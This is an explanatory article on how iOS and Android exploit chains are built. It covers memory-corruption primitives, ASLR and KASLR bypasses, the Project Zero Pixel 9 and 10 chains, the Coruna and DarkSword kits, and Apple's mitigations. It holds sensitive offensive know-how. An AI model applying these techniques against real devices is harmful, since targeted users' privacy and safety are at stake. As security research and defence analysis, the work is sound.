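# Chaining vulnerabilities on iOS and Android, and why a single AI prompt struggles to do it

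## Why one flaw is rarely enough to take over a phone

iOS and Android both isolate apps from one another and from the operating system, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one program can usually do only what that program can do. Taking control of the whole phone means exploiting several flaws in sequence, each using the access gained from the one before. Security researchers call this sequence an exploit chain. The best-known users of exploit chains are mercenary spyware companies, which sell to governments that want to get into a particular person's phone. In October 2025, Apple said that such attacks cost millions of dollars to develop, and that the only system-level attacks on iOS it had seen in real use came from mercenary spyware.

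How much an AI model can reduce that cost depends on what the work involves, and much of it comes after someone has found the flaw.

### From a bug to an exploit

A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules. Researchers often first notice one when they feed a program malformed data and it crashes. The crash alone gives little indication of how serious the flaw is. Dolby's audio decoder ships on most Android phones. When Dolby described a serious flaw in it, the company stressed that the usual result on other kinds of device was a crash or restart of the media player. Project Zero (2026), a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, replied that this is true of "even the most severe memory corruption vulnerabilities". Most security teams therefore rate a flaw by the greatest access an attacker could get from it.

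Researchers often stop at a proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers the flaw and demonstrates the risk. GitHub Security Lab's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) distinguishes this from attack tooling that has to work reliably on a stranger's phone. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have. To build one, the attacker develops primitives, which are limited, reusable abilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen location.

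Apple's bounty programme pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and the payment depends on how far along this progression they get. Researchers can prove their level by capturing "Target Flags", which Apple's operating systems now contain. Capturing a flag shows that a researcher can control a register (one of the processor's small internal stores), read and write memory freely, or run code of their choice.

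Turning a bug into a working exploit can take weeks. Project Zero found the Dolby flaw in under two days, after about three weeks of preparation, and estimates that exploiting it took eight person-weeks. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue in *The History of iOS Exploits* that iPhone bugs are useless to someone who cannot exploit them, and that the people who know how have stopped publishing their techniques. Both work for iVerify, which sells phone security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

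### The layers of a phone

The Android Open Source Project's *Security updates and resources* ranks the code on a phone by how much power it has, from "constrained" at the bottom to the secure hardware at the top. Code near the bottom normally handles data from strangers. A web page goes to the browser's renderer, the process that interprets and draws it, and an audio file goes to a decoder. These processes get very few permissions. Before Android 7.0, one large media server handled work such as audio decoding. The Android Open Source Project then split it into smaller processes so that each would have fewer permissions.

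Each ordinary app runs in a sandbox, which confines it to the few files, services and devices it needs. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives every app its own user ID and process, as if each app were a different person with an account on a shared computer. SELinux, a set of system-wide rules, also limits which kinds of program may touch which resources. Since Android 8.0, a filter called seccomp has further reduced the requests an app can make to the system's core. iOS works similarly. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app has its own home directory, the system partition is read-only, and an app needs "entitlements" for sensitive functions. Because the entitlements are part of the app's digital signature, nobody can change them afterwards.

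Privileged services have more access than apps, and they manage the device or hold personal data for many apps. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ranks above these services and controls the hardware and every other program. It also enforces the sandboxes, so an attacker who controls it can remove them. Android counts device drivers, the code that operates components such as the graphics chip, as part of the kernel, and a flaw in a driver can be as valuable to an attacker as a flaw in the rest of the kernel. A few components, such as the secure element, are designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the kernel.

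Apple publishes what it will pay for reaching each layer, and the price climbs steeply.

| Where the attacker starts | What the attacker ends up controlling | Apple's top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page in Safari | The process that handles the page | $10,000 |
| Malicious web page in Safari | Privileged software outside the browser's sandbox | $300,000 |
| Malicious web page in Safari | The kernel | $1,000,000 |
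| Malicious app on the phone | The kernel | $500,000 |
| Phone number or email address, no action by the victim | Software outside the kernel | $350,000 |
| Phone number or email address, no action by the victim | The kernel | $2,000,000 |

Apple's reward for running code inside Safari's web process, which many people would call hacking the browser, is one percent of its reward for taking over the phone starting from the same web page. The rewards reflect Apple's priorities rather than the labour involved, but they give a fair idea of how little an isolated browser exploit is worth.

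Rating flaws by layer can understate the harm they do in combination. Android rates remote code execution as Moderate in a constrained process and Critical in the kernel. Project Zero's chain against Google's Pixel 9 used two flaws that were both initially rated Moderate, but together they gave control of the phone. Android has since told the team that it will rate flaws like the one in the decoder as Critical.

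### How a mistake in memory becomes control

Programmers write much of a phone's system software in C and C++, languages that require them to manage memory themselves. Memory is like a long row of numbered cells, and each cell's number is its address. A program reserves a stretch of cells for each piece of data. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) divides mistakes in managing memory into two families. In an out-of-bounds error, the program reads or writes beyond the end of its stretch. In a use-after-free error, it releases a stretch but keeps using the old address after other data has been stored there. Either error can let the program change cells that belong to something else.

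The damage depends on what those cells hold. Many hold pointers, which are stored addresses, and the processor uses some of them to find its next instructions. An attacker who overwrites one of these can send the program somewhere its developers never intended. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of attacks that used unpatched flaws, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 35% of the flaws to memory corruption. That figure covers all products, including phones. Other flaws were errors in logic or permission checks, which an attacker can sometimes exploit without the work described here.

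Memory bugs differ a lot in how much control they give an attacker. *PrimSynth* (2026), a paper on flaws in Linux, the kernel Android uses, cites a model in which an ideal primitive has five properties: it works at any address, with any content, for any operation, any number of times and at any moment. Exploits can work with less. *Aftershock* (2026) sorted 17 verified exploits for the Android kernel by the strongest write each achieved. Ten could write any value to any address. Four could change the value at any address, but only in a restricted way, such as lowering it. Three could write any value, but only to certain addresses.

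An attacker with a weak primitive tries to use it to gain a stronger one. Suppose a bug allows a write only to neighbouring memory cells, and one of those cells holds a pointer to data. By changing that pointer, the attacker can choose where the program later reads and writes through it. In *SoK*, a survey of memory attacks and defences, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert model an exploit as a graph with loops because real attackers repeat steps several times, gaining knowledge or power each time.

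Phone makers know they will not find every such bug, so they add mitigations, which are defences that leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. One basic mitigation stops data from running as code. Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and an attacker could once send instructions disguised as other data, such as a picture, and then make the processor run them. Modern processors let the system mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Apple calls its version Execute Never, and makes a tightly controlled exception for Safari's JavaScript compiler, which has to produce new instructions as it runs.

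Attackers got around the ban by reusing code already in the program. *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a Portland State University course text, describes return-oriented programming, in which the attacker strings together fragments of that code, each a few instructions long. The ban doesn't block these fragments because they are all legitimate, executable code. But the attacker has to know where they are.

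Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. A wrong guess usually causes a crash. If *n* bits of an address are unknown and every value is equally likely, a blind guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right. That is 1 in 16 for four bits and about 1 in 16.8 million for 24.

A well-known weakness of ASLR is that it moves a whole region at once, so the distances inside the region stay the same. An attacker with a copy of the same software can measure those distances in advance and then needs only one leaked pointer to locate everything in the region. If a function lies at distance *d* from the start of its region, and the leaked pointer shows that the function is now at address *a*, the region starts at *a* − *d*. Adding the other known distances to that starting address gives the rest of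 the addresses.

An attacker often needs an information leak as well as a way to write to memory. Jacobs and colleagues explain that to overwrite a code pointer, the attacker may have to know both where the pointer is and what address to put in it. In its first post on the Pixel 9, Project Zero (2026) explains that the Dolby flaw let it write data of its choice to an address of its choice, but that this was of limited use because someone who only sends a message has no way of knowing a valid address.

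Some exploits work without a read primitive, as three of the 17 in *Aftershock* did. An overflow into adjacent memory requires knowing only the distance to the target, which randomization does not change. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes a value that the program trusts, such as a record of whether the current user is an administrator, without altering the flow of instructions. The location of the code then hardly matters, although the attacker still has to reach the value.

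### The stages of a chain

Because of these layers and mitigations, an attack usually has several stages. The attacker first needs a way in, through a flaw in code that handles data from outside. An information leak then defeats randomization, so that the flaw can be used to run code instead of just causing a crash. That code is still confined to a sandboxed process, so the attacker needs a sandbox escape, which uses a flaw in a component the process can still reach. The last stage is privilege escalation, the move from a restricted program to one with more power, often the kernel. If the kernel has its own random layout, the attacker needs another leak.

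GitHub Security Lab's 2020 chain, for example, used three flaws. One in the audio code of Google's Chrome browser gave control of the renderer, another in Chrome's payment code allowed an escape from the sandbox, and a third in a Qualcomm graphics driver gave control of the kernel. One researcher built the chain, working backwards from the kernel, with no special resources beyond time, though some crucial parts never got beyond Chrome's beta version. Real attackers build similar chains. Charrier and colleagues describe one that ran from Chrome's renderer through a Qualcomm graphics library to the Qualcomm driver. Their count of mobile flaws that attackers used before a fix existed rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because several chains contained three or more. On iPhones, Apple's hardware defences can add further steps.

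A chain can need fewer bugs than it has stages, and this one took two bugs to get from an incoming message to the kernel. The Dolby flaw also let the decoder read past the data it had just received. This was harmless on its own, since the memory there held only data the sender already knew, and Project Zero did not report it as a separate vulnerability. Combined with the write, it provided the leak that the exploit needed. The sandbox escape and the privilege escalation also became a single stage, because the decoder could reach a flawed driver from inside its sandbox.

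Some attackers do not need to compromise the kernel. Between July 2024 and February 2025, someone uploaded suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The images exploited a flaw in Quram, Samsung's own image library. A Samsung service that supplies AI features to other apps periodically scans the phone's pictures, and it ran Quram inside its own process without a further sandbox. The service could already read every photo and video in the phone's shared media store, so an attacker who took it over could read them too. The same flaw also let an attacker defeat randomization. Samsung fixed it in April 2025. Project Zero (2025), which analyzed the exploit, doubts that the small number of public reports means such image attacks on Android are rare.

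The need for a chain protects the phone as a whole much better than it protects any one kind of data. How well it protects that data depends on which programs can read it. An attacker can steal photographs without compromising the kernel, for example, by taking over an app that already has access to them.

### Clicks and days

Two more pairs of terms describe how a chain reaches its victim and how fresh its flaws are.

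A one-click attack needs a single action from the victim, such as opening a link. Charrier and colleagues classify the Samsung exploit as one-click because the images seem to have arrived through WhatsApp, which is not designed to download pictures from unknown senders automatically, so the victim would have had to tap on one. A zero-click attack needs nothing from the victim, not even opening a message. The Dolby flaw allowed a zero-click attack because Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the user interacts with it. Project Zero warns that AI features like this transcription could greatly increase the amount of code a stranger can reach without a click.

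A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker has not yet fixed, though Charrier and colleagues count only those that attackers used before a patch was public. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix, but is still present on devices that have not been updated. A chain can include both kinds. In late 2025, Google's analysts obtained a chain that used two n-days and a zero-day against a SonicWall remote-access appliance.

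N-days are worth less to an attacker because a patch for any link breaks the chain on every phone that has installed it, unless the attacker has a replacement. For the same reason, Project Zero wants makers to treat at least one bug in a chain as urgent. Replacements for the last link on Android do not seem scarce, because the team told Dolby there was strong evidence that exploit sellers have kernel privilege escalation flaws for most Android devices.

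## How an Android chain is put together: the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10

Google Project Zero's chain against the Pixel 9 is unusually well documented because the team published both exploits and estimated how long each part took. The team says it built the chain because phone makers and other researchers had questioned whether anyone could exploit flaws like the one in Dolby's decoder, and whether controlling a media decoder would be useful in practice. The attacker starts with only the ability to send the victim an audio message and ends in control of the kernel.

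### From an audio message to the media process

Google Messages can use every decoder on the phone, including Dolby's, to transcribe incoming audio automatically. Hardly any genuine message needs the Dolby decoder, because Android phones have no encoder for Dolby's formats, which are used mostly for films and television. Google Project Zero argues that excluding such rarely used decoders from automatic transcription would protect users from the worst flaws in them.

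A Dolby file includes the size of each block of extra data, and the format sets no upper limit on that size. The decoder rounds the size up before reserving memory for the block. If the size is close to the largest number the processor can hold, rounding makes it wrap round to a tiny number, like a car's mileage counter going from 999,999 to 0. The decoder then reserves too little memory and copies the data into it, overwriting the memory beyond. Overflows of this type tend to write so much that they are hard to exploit. Here, a second length in the file stops the copying early, so the attacker can choose how much to overwrite and what to write.

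The exploit targeted a pointer just past the reserved area that tells the decoder where to write the next piece of incoming data. Because of ASLR, the attacker doesn't know any full address, but can move the pointer a short way within the same region by overwriting only its last digits. By repeating this, the exploit changed the decoder's record of how much memory it had. Later writes could then reach two function pointers much further away, which the decoder uses constantly. Overwriting those let the attacker make the decoder call existing functions in a chosen order.

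Even this needed luck, because some of the low digits are random too. The exploit had to guess two of them, each with 16 roughly equally likely values, so both guesses are right about once in 256 tries. A wrong guess only crashes the decoder, which restarts after about three seconds, so the attacker can resend the message until it works. Project Zero puts the average wait at around six minutes. If the phone picks a new layout at every restart, the average should be 256 × 3 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes, but neither wait would deter an attacker much. ASLR was still the hardest defence to get past. The exploit's author concluded that randomising the low digits of an address slows an attacker far more than randomising the high ones.

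At this point the exploit could call existing functions but could not yet run the attacker's own code. The author usually takes that last step by saving a code library to storage and loading it, or by marking a region of memory as executable, but SELinux blocked both. A colleague, Jann Horn, suggested a debugging facility that lets a process overwrite its own memory, including its instructions. The media process had permission to use it. Project Zero thinks bypassing SELinux probably takes extra work only the first time, since an attacker can reuse the same method.

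The seccomp filter should have blocked one of the requests this step relied on, but the Pixel 9 shipped without it. Android's public source code includes a suitable filter for media decoders, and Samsung's Galaxy S24 enforces it. With the filter in place, the attacker would probably have had to build the whole next stage out of fragments of existing code, which the team estimates would have added at least a person-month of work. The filter would not have stopped the chain, because the attacker could still have reached the next flaw using only requests that decoding needs.

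### From the media process to the kernel

The attacker could now run any code inside the media process, but that process is sandboxed to limit what an attacker can reach. When Google introduced the sandbox, a compromised decoder had no access to the camera, microphone, photos, phone functions, Bluetooth or the internet, according to the Android Developers Blog (2016). The Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening* describes the earlier design, in which a single media server had access to the camera, audio, files and network.

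The Pixel 9 has a hardware component called BigWave that speeds up AV1 video decoding, and programs in the media sandbox can open its driver. The Dolby decoder handles only audio and has no obvious need for video hardware, but it could still reach the driver because SELinux grants permissions to a whole class of media decoders rather than to each one.

Jenkins found the driver with a tool he had written to list the drivers reachable from a given sandbox (Google Project Zero, 2026). He read the driver's code for a couple of hours and found three flaws. Someone had already reported one of them in February 2024, and it was still there in June 2025, although fixing it meant swapping two lines.

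The flaw he used is a use-after-free that depends on timing. A program hands BigWave a job, and a separate kernel thread carries it out while the program waits up to 16 seconds for the result. If enough other jobs are ahead in the queue, the wait can run out just as the thread starts on this one. If the program then closes the driver, the kernel frees the memory that describes the job while the thread is still using it. An attacker who fills that memory with other data can make the thread write about two kilobytes to an address of their choice, with nearly full control over what it writes.

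The attacker still has to know which address to choose. The kernel's own randomization (KASLR) is meant to hide that address, but on Pixel phones it did not. The kernel normally runs at randomized addresses, but Linux also makes all of the phone's physical memory accessible through a second range of addresses, called the linear map. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) explains that on Android phones this range begins at a fixed address. If the range begins at *B* and physical memory begins at *M*, then data stored at physical address *P* also appears at *B* + (*P* − *M*). *B* and *M* never change, and on a Pixel the kernel's physical address *P* doesn't either, because the phone loads the kernel into the same place in physical memory at every start. An attacker with a copy of the software can therefore work out the addresses in advance.

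Linux's developers fixed the linear map in place to leave room for memory that someone might add to a running system. They could have kept the randomization as well, but decided against the engineering effort. Both they and the Pixel team consider the present behaviour intended. Some other phones, such as Samsung's S25, load the kernel at a random physical address, but this helps only partly. In a test on a Samsung S23, Google Project Zero filled about five gigabytes of memory after each of 100 restarts, and some physical pages came under the test program's control every time. An attacker can use such pages to put data at a predictable kernel address without knowing where the kernel itself is. Project Zero estimates that effective kernel randomization would have added roughly six weeks to the BigWave exploit, and says it might then have dropped the attempt.

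The BigWave write was powerful, but each use also overwrote the memory around its target. Jenkins used it first to find where the kernel's code was, and then to redirect a table of file-handling functions so that ordinary file operations could read or write any kernel memory. A mitigation called control-flow integrity restricts which functions the kernel will call through such a table, so he substituted other functions of the permitted kind, a technique he had learned from a real attack. He then switched off SELinux's enforcement and gave one of his own processes the identity of root, the user with full privileges. The damage to neighbouring memory was mostly harmless, although the phone seemed to crash when he turned Wi-Fi on or off.

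Memory tagging might have interfered with the exploit chain. With tagging, the processor labels each piece of memory and each pointer to it, and can stop a program when the labels differ. Pixel phones have supported it since the Pixel 8, but Google leaves it off unless the user turns on Advanced Protection mode. Google Project Zero expects Apple's version to make kernel flaws like BigWave's harder to exploit, but doesn't rule out an attack succeeding.

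Pixel's security team originally lowered the flaw's severity from High to Moderate, reasoning that an attacker must start from a privileged process. This chain started from a sandboxed decoder that a stranger could take over with an audio message.

### Joining the exploits, and the total effort

Joining the two exploits into a chain took more work, because the Dolby exploit had to deliver the BigWave exploit as a small block of raw code that would run wherever it landed. Jenkins's version took up 500 kilobytes and relied on standard libraries, so he needed compact replacements for the parts he used. He pasted his source code into Google's Gemini model and asked it to write them. The result did not compile, so he pasted back the error messages, got different errors, and had a working file after four or five rounds. The exploit shrank to 7 kilobytes. Gemini also helped with the scripts that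 generated pieces of the malicious audio file, and in both cases it did routine programming to a specialist's design.

To demonstrate the finished chain, Google Project Zero used it to take a photograph and send the image to a remote address. The media sandbox is there partly to keep a compromised decoder from reaching the camera and the internet.

The team's own estimates of the work, including the later move to the Pixel 10, are as follows.

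| Stage | Preparation | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder (Pixel 9) | About 3 weeks studying the decoder and setting up tools | Under 2 days | 8 person-weeks |
| BigWave driver (Pixel 9) | About 4 weeks writing the driver analysis tool | Under 1 day | 3 weeks for a basic proof of concept |
| New video driver (Pixel 10) | No separate estimate | 2 hours | Under 1 day |

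On the Pixel 9, the exploit work adds up to about 11 weeks and the preparation to about seven more, though much of the preparation can be reused in later research. The real total must be higher, since the BigWave figure covers only a basic proof of concept and the team also reviewed other audio decoders, with mixed results. If seccomp and the kernel's randomization had worked as documented, they would have added ten weeks or more in total, nearly doubling the exploit work.

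Google Project Zero was surprised by how little effort it took to find the flaws for a zero-click Android chain, and thinks a well-resourced attacker could do it in a matter of person-weeks. That estimate is for specialists, however. The researcher who wrote the Dolby exploit felt lucky to have Horn and Jenkins available when SELinux blocked the familiar methods, and a less experienced attacker might have stopped there.

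### Moving the chain to the Pixel 10

Google Project Zero then set out to build a similar chain for the Pixel 10. The Dolby flaw was present there too, and most of the changes replaced positions in the Pixel 9's copy of the library with those in the Pixel 10's. On the Pixel 9, the exploit overwrote a function used in a check for corrupted memory with its own code. The Pixel 10 instead uses pointer authentication for that purpose, in which the processor verifies a signature on the address a function will return to, so the old function was not available. After some trial and error, the team found another function it could safely overwrite.

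The second stage did not carry over, because the Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver. Instead, the media sandbox could reach a driver that BigWave's developers had written for a new video chip. Jenkins and Horn spent two hours reading through it and found a flaw much easier to exploit than BigWave's.

Programs can ask this driver to make the chip's control registers appear in their own memory. The driver did not check how much memory a program asked for, so a program that requested more than the registers occupy also received the physical memory that follows them. On this phone, that includes the entire kernel, both code and data. Because Pixels always load the kernel in the same place, the attacker also knew its exact distance from the registers, and the attack did not depend on a race condition. Five lines of code were enough to read and write kernel memory, and the team wrote the full exploit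 in less than a day.

Jenkins had needed three weeks to build a proof of concept against BigWave. What he learned there probably helped him work faster on the Pixel 10, but he was faster mainly because the flaw was easier to exploit. He had hoped his BigWave reports would prompt the developers to check their other drivers for obvious mistakes. Five months later, a cursory reading was enough to find the Pixel 10 flaw. Google has since patched the flaws in both chains, so the published exploits work only on phones without the updates.

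### How much depends on the exact phone

The Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 are successive models from one maker, but half of the chain still had to be replaced. Phones from different makers vary more. Jenkins (2024) surveyed three phones and found little besides the graphics driver that an ordinary app could reach on a Pixel 7. On a Xiaomi and an Asus phone with MediaTek chips, apps could reach several other drivers, including one for decoding JPEG images. MediaTek maintained separate versions of the JPEG driver and had fixed a serious flaw in the version on the Asus phone, while the fully updated Xiaomi phone still had it.

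In *The Doom of Device Drivers*, Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of survey to 131 recent Android devices from seven makers. They extracted the access rules from each phone's software and found 11 non-graphics drivers that ordinary apps could reach on at least some devices. These included drivers for signal processors and AI chips.

Graphics drivers are the main exception to this variety. GitHub's *The Android kernel mitigations obstacle race* (2022) points out that apps can reach these drivers on every Android device, and that most phones use graphics chips from either Qualcomm or Arm, so an attacker can attack nearly every Android phone with a few flaws. Four of the five full Android chains in Google's 2023 review went through a graphics driver, according to Google figures cited by Maar and colleagues.

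Browser escapes have also become more dependent on the device. Charrier and colleagues found that every browser sandbox escape discovered in 2025 relied on a component of the underlying operating system or hardware, such as the graphics library for a particular family of chips, rather than on a general flaw in the browser's sandbox. An attacker who wants to reach many device models therefore needs a flaw in a component they share, or a set of alternative exploits for the later stages.

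### When two bugs are enough

Maar and colleagues describe two usual routes from a compromised app to the kernel. The attacker can first take over a more privileged process, which can reach more of the kernel, and attack the kernel from there. Or the attacker can skip that stage and attack a driver that the app itself can open.

A real attack on Samsung phones took the longer route. The attackers used one flaw to escape the Samsung browser's sandbox, another in the Mali graphics driver to gain the privileges of a core system service, and a third in the kernel's sound driver (Jenkins, 2023). They needed the system service's privileges because ordinary apps cannot reach the sound driver.

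GitHub Security Lab's 2021 chain needed three flaws because it started in Chrome's renderer, which runs as what Android calls an isolated process, with far fewer privileges than a normal app. The lab could not launch its kernel exploit from there, so it first used a flaw in Chrome's payment code to gain the privileges of an ordinary app. It then needed only one more flaw, in Qualcomm's graphics driver, because every app on a Qualcomm phone uses that driver to draw on the screen. The lab could trigger the driver flaw on phones as different as the Pixel 4 and Samsung's Galaxy S20. The Pixel 9 chain did not need the middle stage because the decoder could already reach a vulnerable driver.

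Chains this short date back to at least 2021. *Typhoon Mangkhut*, a Black Hat presentation from that year, describes taking over a Pixel 4 remotely with one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and one in Binder, the part of Android's kernel that carries messages between processes. Longer chains were still found in 2025, so short ones have not become the rule.

Driver flaws are common enough to make short chains a continuing problem. Google's threat analysts have detected attackers using 16 of them on Android since 2023. After receiving crash logs from a real attack, Jenkins (2024) and his colleagues found six flaws in a single Qualcomm driver in two and a half months, including one that attackers were already using.

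Many flaws are less useful to an attacker than the ones in the Pixel chains. The researcher who wrote the Dolby exploit called that flaw exceptionally good because it provided both a controllable write and a leak, and happened to be next to useful data. Jenkins had less luck with the JPEG driver on the MediaTek phones. He used one of its flaws to write zeros into memory that the kernel was using, which he thought would be enough for a full exploit. He built a tool to look for places where those zeros would be useful, but found none and moved on to a different flaw in the same driver.

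## How iPhone chains work and what Apple's defences do to them

An attacker targeting an iPhone through a web page must get through the same kinds of stages as on Android, but with more checks between them. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that iOS bugs often look like bugs on Android or Windows but are far harder to exploit, because Apple builds many of its mitigations into its own processors and adds more every year.

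In March 2026, Google published analyses of two exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, that attackers had used to get past these mitigations. An exploit kit is a set of ready-made exploits, with software that picks the right ones for each phone. Coruna works on iOS 13 to 17.2.1 and DarkSword on iOS 18.4 to 18.7.

### From a web page to the kernel

Safari is built on Apple's browser engine, WebKit, whose JavaScriptCore component runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. Safari handles each page in a tightly sandboxed web process. An attacker who gets a victim to open a malicious page can run JavaScript in that process, but the JavaScript can normally access only what belongs to the page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces how the DarkSword kit got from the web process to the kernel.

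The kit first used a flaw in JavaScriptCore to read and write the web process's memory, with one flaw for iOS versions before 18.6 and another for 18.6 and 18.7. It then used a flaw in dyld, the component that loads shared code into programs, to get past Apple's checks on pointers and run the attacker's code.

That code was still inside the web process's sandbox. Safari gives graphics work to a separate process, which has somewhat more access to the phone. The kit took over this process by exploiting a graphics library that did not properly check some of the values it received. It then used a flaw in the kernel's memory management to take control of a media playback service with wider permissions. Although this flaw was in the kernel, it gave control only of the service, so the kit needed another flaw, a race condition in the kernel's file-system code, to read and write kernel memory.

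DarkSword therefore uses six flaws in total, but only five on any one phone. Two of those five, the graphics flaw and the memory-management flaw, serve only to get the attacker from the web process to a place where they can reach the last flaw. The Pixel 9 chain had no such middle stage.

### Pointer authentication

Pointer authentication makes it harder for an attacker to send a program to the wrong code. When a program stores a pointer to code, the processor calculates a signature from the address and a secret key, and puts it in the unused bits at the top of the pointer. The processor checks the signature before the program follows the pointer, and the program aborts if the signature is wrong. An attacker who overwrites the pointer therefore needs a valid signature as well as a useful address. This hinders return-oriented programming, which depends on replacing many return addresses. Apple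 introduced the feature in 2018 with the A12 chip.

An attacker might try to copy a validly signed pointer to another location. To prevent this, the processor also includes the storage location in many of the signatures, so a return address signed for one location fails the check in another. Ordinary function pointers lack this protection, according to *Operating system integrity*, part of Apple's security guide, so a copied one should still pass the check.

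The signatures cover code pointers and a few important kinds of data pointer. Most data is unsigned, so an attacker who can write to memory can still change a permission setting or a file name. Attackers have also bypassed the signature check itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists five bypasses for the web process, covering successive versions of iOS, and gives no version in which Apple fixed any of them. DarkSword's single bypass worked on every version the kit supported, and Apple fixed it only in iOS 26.3, after Google reported it.

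Apple has also described a hardware weakness in its original version of pointer authentication. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before they know whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it does not. The time this took differed slightly between right and wrong signatures, so an attacker could test signatures without causing a crash.

### Separating kernel memory by type

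Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety*, a post about the iPhone's kernel, argues that defences are most effective early in an exploit, when the attacker has only a weak primitive and has to work around the quirks of one flaw. Once the attacker can read and write memory freely, the remaining steps are the same for every flaw, so a technique that defeats a late defence can be reused in almost any exploit. Pointer authentication in the kernel is a late defence, because attackers usually tackle it only after they can read and write kernel memory.

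Apple introduced kalloc_type in iOS 15 to act earlier. It allocates the kernel's memory and keeps different types of object apart. To exploit a use-after-free, attackers usually try to make the kernel treat the same memory as two types of object at once. In Apple's example, one type begins with an address and another begins with a time in seconds, which a program may be allowed to set. If both objects occupy the same memory, setting the time to 5,000 also makes the kernel use 5,000 as an address, so the attacker can choose where the kernel reads or writes.

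Attackers used to arrange this by freeing the vulnerable object and everything around it, until the kernel took back the whole region and used it for something else. In iOS 14, Apple stopped different memory zones from reusing each other's addresses and moved pure data, such as file contents, into a separate area. kalloc_type also divides objects of similar size among several zones, and the assignment changes when the phone restarts. After the vulnerable object is freed, only an object of a type assigned to the same zone can take its place.

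Apple worked out how this would have affected SockPuppet, a 2019 kernel flaw whose original exploit worked almost every time. On an iPhone 13 Pro with a test version of iOS 16, the kernel had 194 types of the relevant size and treated some of them as indistinguishable, which left 90 groups to spread evenly over 11 zones. Apple calculated that an exploit relying on one replacement type would succeed 8% of the time. A simple count gives about the same answer. Each zone holds about eight groups, so the vulnerable object's group shares its zone with about seven of the other 89, and 7/89 is roughly 8%.

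An attacker could prepare a different method for each type that might turn up in the zone. Apple estimates that this approach would succeed at most about 92% of the time. The attacker would have to develop many methods to reach that rate, and a failed kernel exploit often crashes the phone. The estimate comes from a theoretical analysis whose assumptions mostly favoured the attacker.

Separating objects by type doesn't prevent overflows. A program that writes past the end of an object changes whatever comes next in memory, regardless of its type. Types that share a zone can still replace each other. Both exploit kits had working kernel exploits for versions of iOS that included kalloc_type.

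### Protecting the page tables

On the Pixel 10, the flawed video driver let an attacker overwrite the kernel's code. iPhones since the iPhone 7 have blocked this in hardware. Once the phone has started, the memory controller blocks all writes to the memory that holds that code. An attacker who can write elsewhere in kernel memory may target the page tables instead. These record which physical memory each address maps to, and whether programs may write to it or execute it. iOS runs only code with a valid signature, but someone who could edit the page tables could mark unsigned spyware as executable.

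Apple first guarded the page tables with the Page Protection Layer. On phones with an A15 chip or later, the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM) has replaced it. SPTM has more privilege than the kernel, so control of the kernel is not enough to change the tables. A second component, the Trusted Execution Monitor, enforces the rules on which code may run. Apple gave it less privilege than SPTM, so that an attacker who took it over would still not control the page tables.

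This is also a late defence. Coruna included five exploits to defeat it, but DarkSword didn't need any because its developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, including the spyware. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the kit therefore never had to run unsigned native code, which the page-table protections prevent. One of the spyware programs it delivered could still copy the victim's messages, saved passwords, location history and health data.

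The table counts what each kit contained for each step.

| What the attacker has to do | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write memory in Safari's web process | 5 | 2 |
| Get past pointer authentication there | 5 | 1 |
| Escape the sandbox | 2 | 2 |
| Read and write kernel memory | 6 | 1 |
| Get past page-table protection | 5 | None needed |
| Total | 23 | 6 |

Coruna is larger mainly because it covers more than four years of iOS releases. On a fairly recent phone with iOS 16.5, for example, it would need one exploit from each row, for a total of five, the same number as DarkSword. Google lists sandbox escapes only for versions of iOS 16. On other versions, the kernel exploit could perhaps run from inside the web process, which would make a separate escape unnecessary.

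### Memory tagging

Apple's newest defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), combines separation by type with memory tagging, which Pixel phones offer as an option. Memory tagging labels each piece of memory and each pointer with a small number called a tag. In Arm's design, a tag has four bits, so it can take 16 values.

Suppose a program reserves cells 320 to 351, and the system tags them 5. The program's pointer then holds the address 320 and the tag 5. The next block, cells 352 to 383, belongs to something else and has the tag 9. If the program uses its pointer to write to cell 351, the tags match and the write goes ahead. If a flaw makes the program keep writing into cell 352, the processor stops it because the pointer's tag, 5, doesn't match the memory's tag, 9.

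Tagging catches a use-after-free in the same way. When the system reuses the block that the program has released, it gives the block a new tag, say 12. The old pointer still carries tag 5, so the processor stops any program that uses it.

If the system chose every tag at random from 16 equally likely values, a stray access would find a matching tag 1 time in 16 (6.25%). An exploit that needed two independent matches would get both 1 time in 256. An ordinary overflow can't find a match, because the system always gives neighbouring blocks different tags. A chance match is possible when the attacker can jump to memory further away, or waits for released memory to be reused.

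A chance of 1 in 16 would be weak protection for a program that restarts quietly after each crash, since an attacker who tried 11 times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. The Dolby exploit on the Pixel 9 had worse odds and succeeded by resending its message. In the kernel, a mismatch crashes the whole phone, which the victim may notice. The crash also leaves a log that can lead Apple to the flaw. DarkSword delivered three spyware programs, and two of them deleted crash logs, but they could do so only after the exploits had worked.

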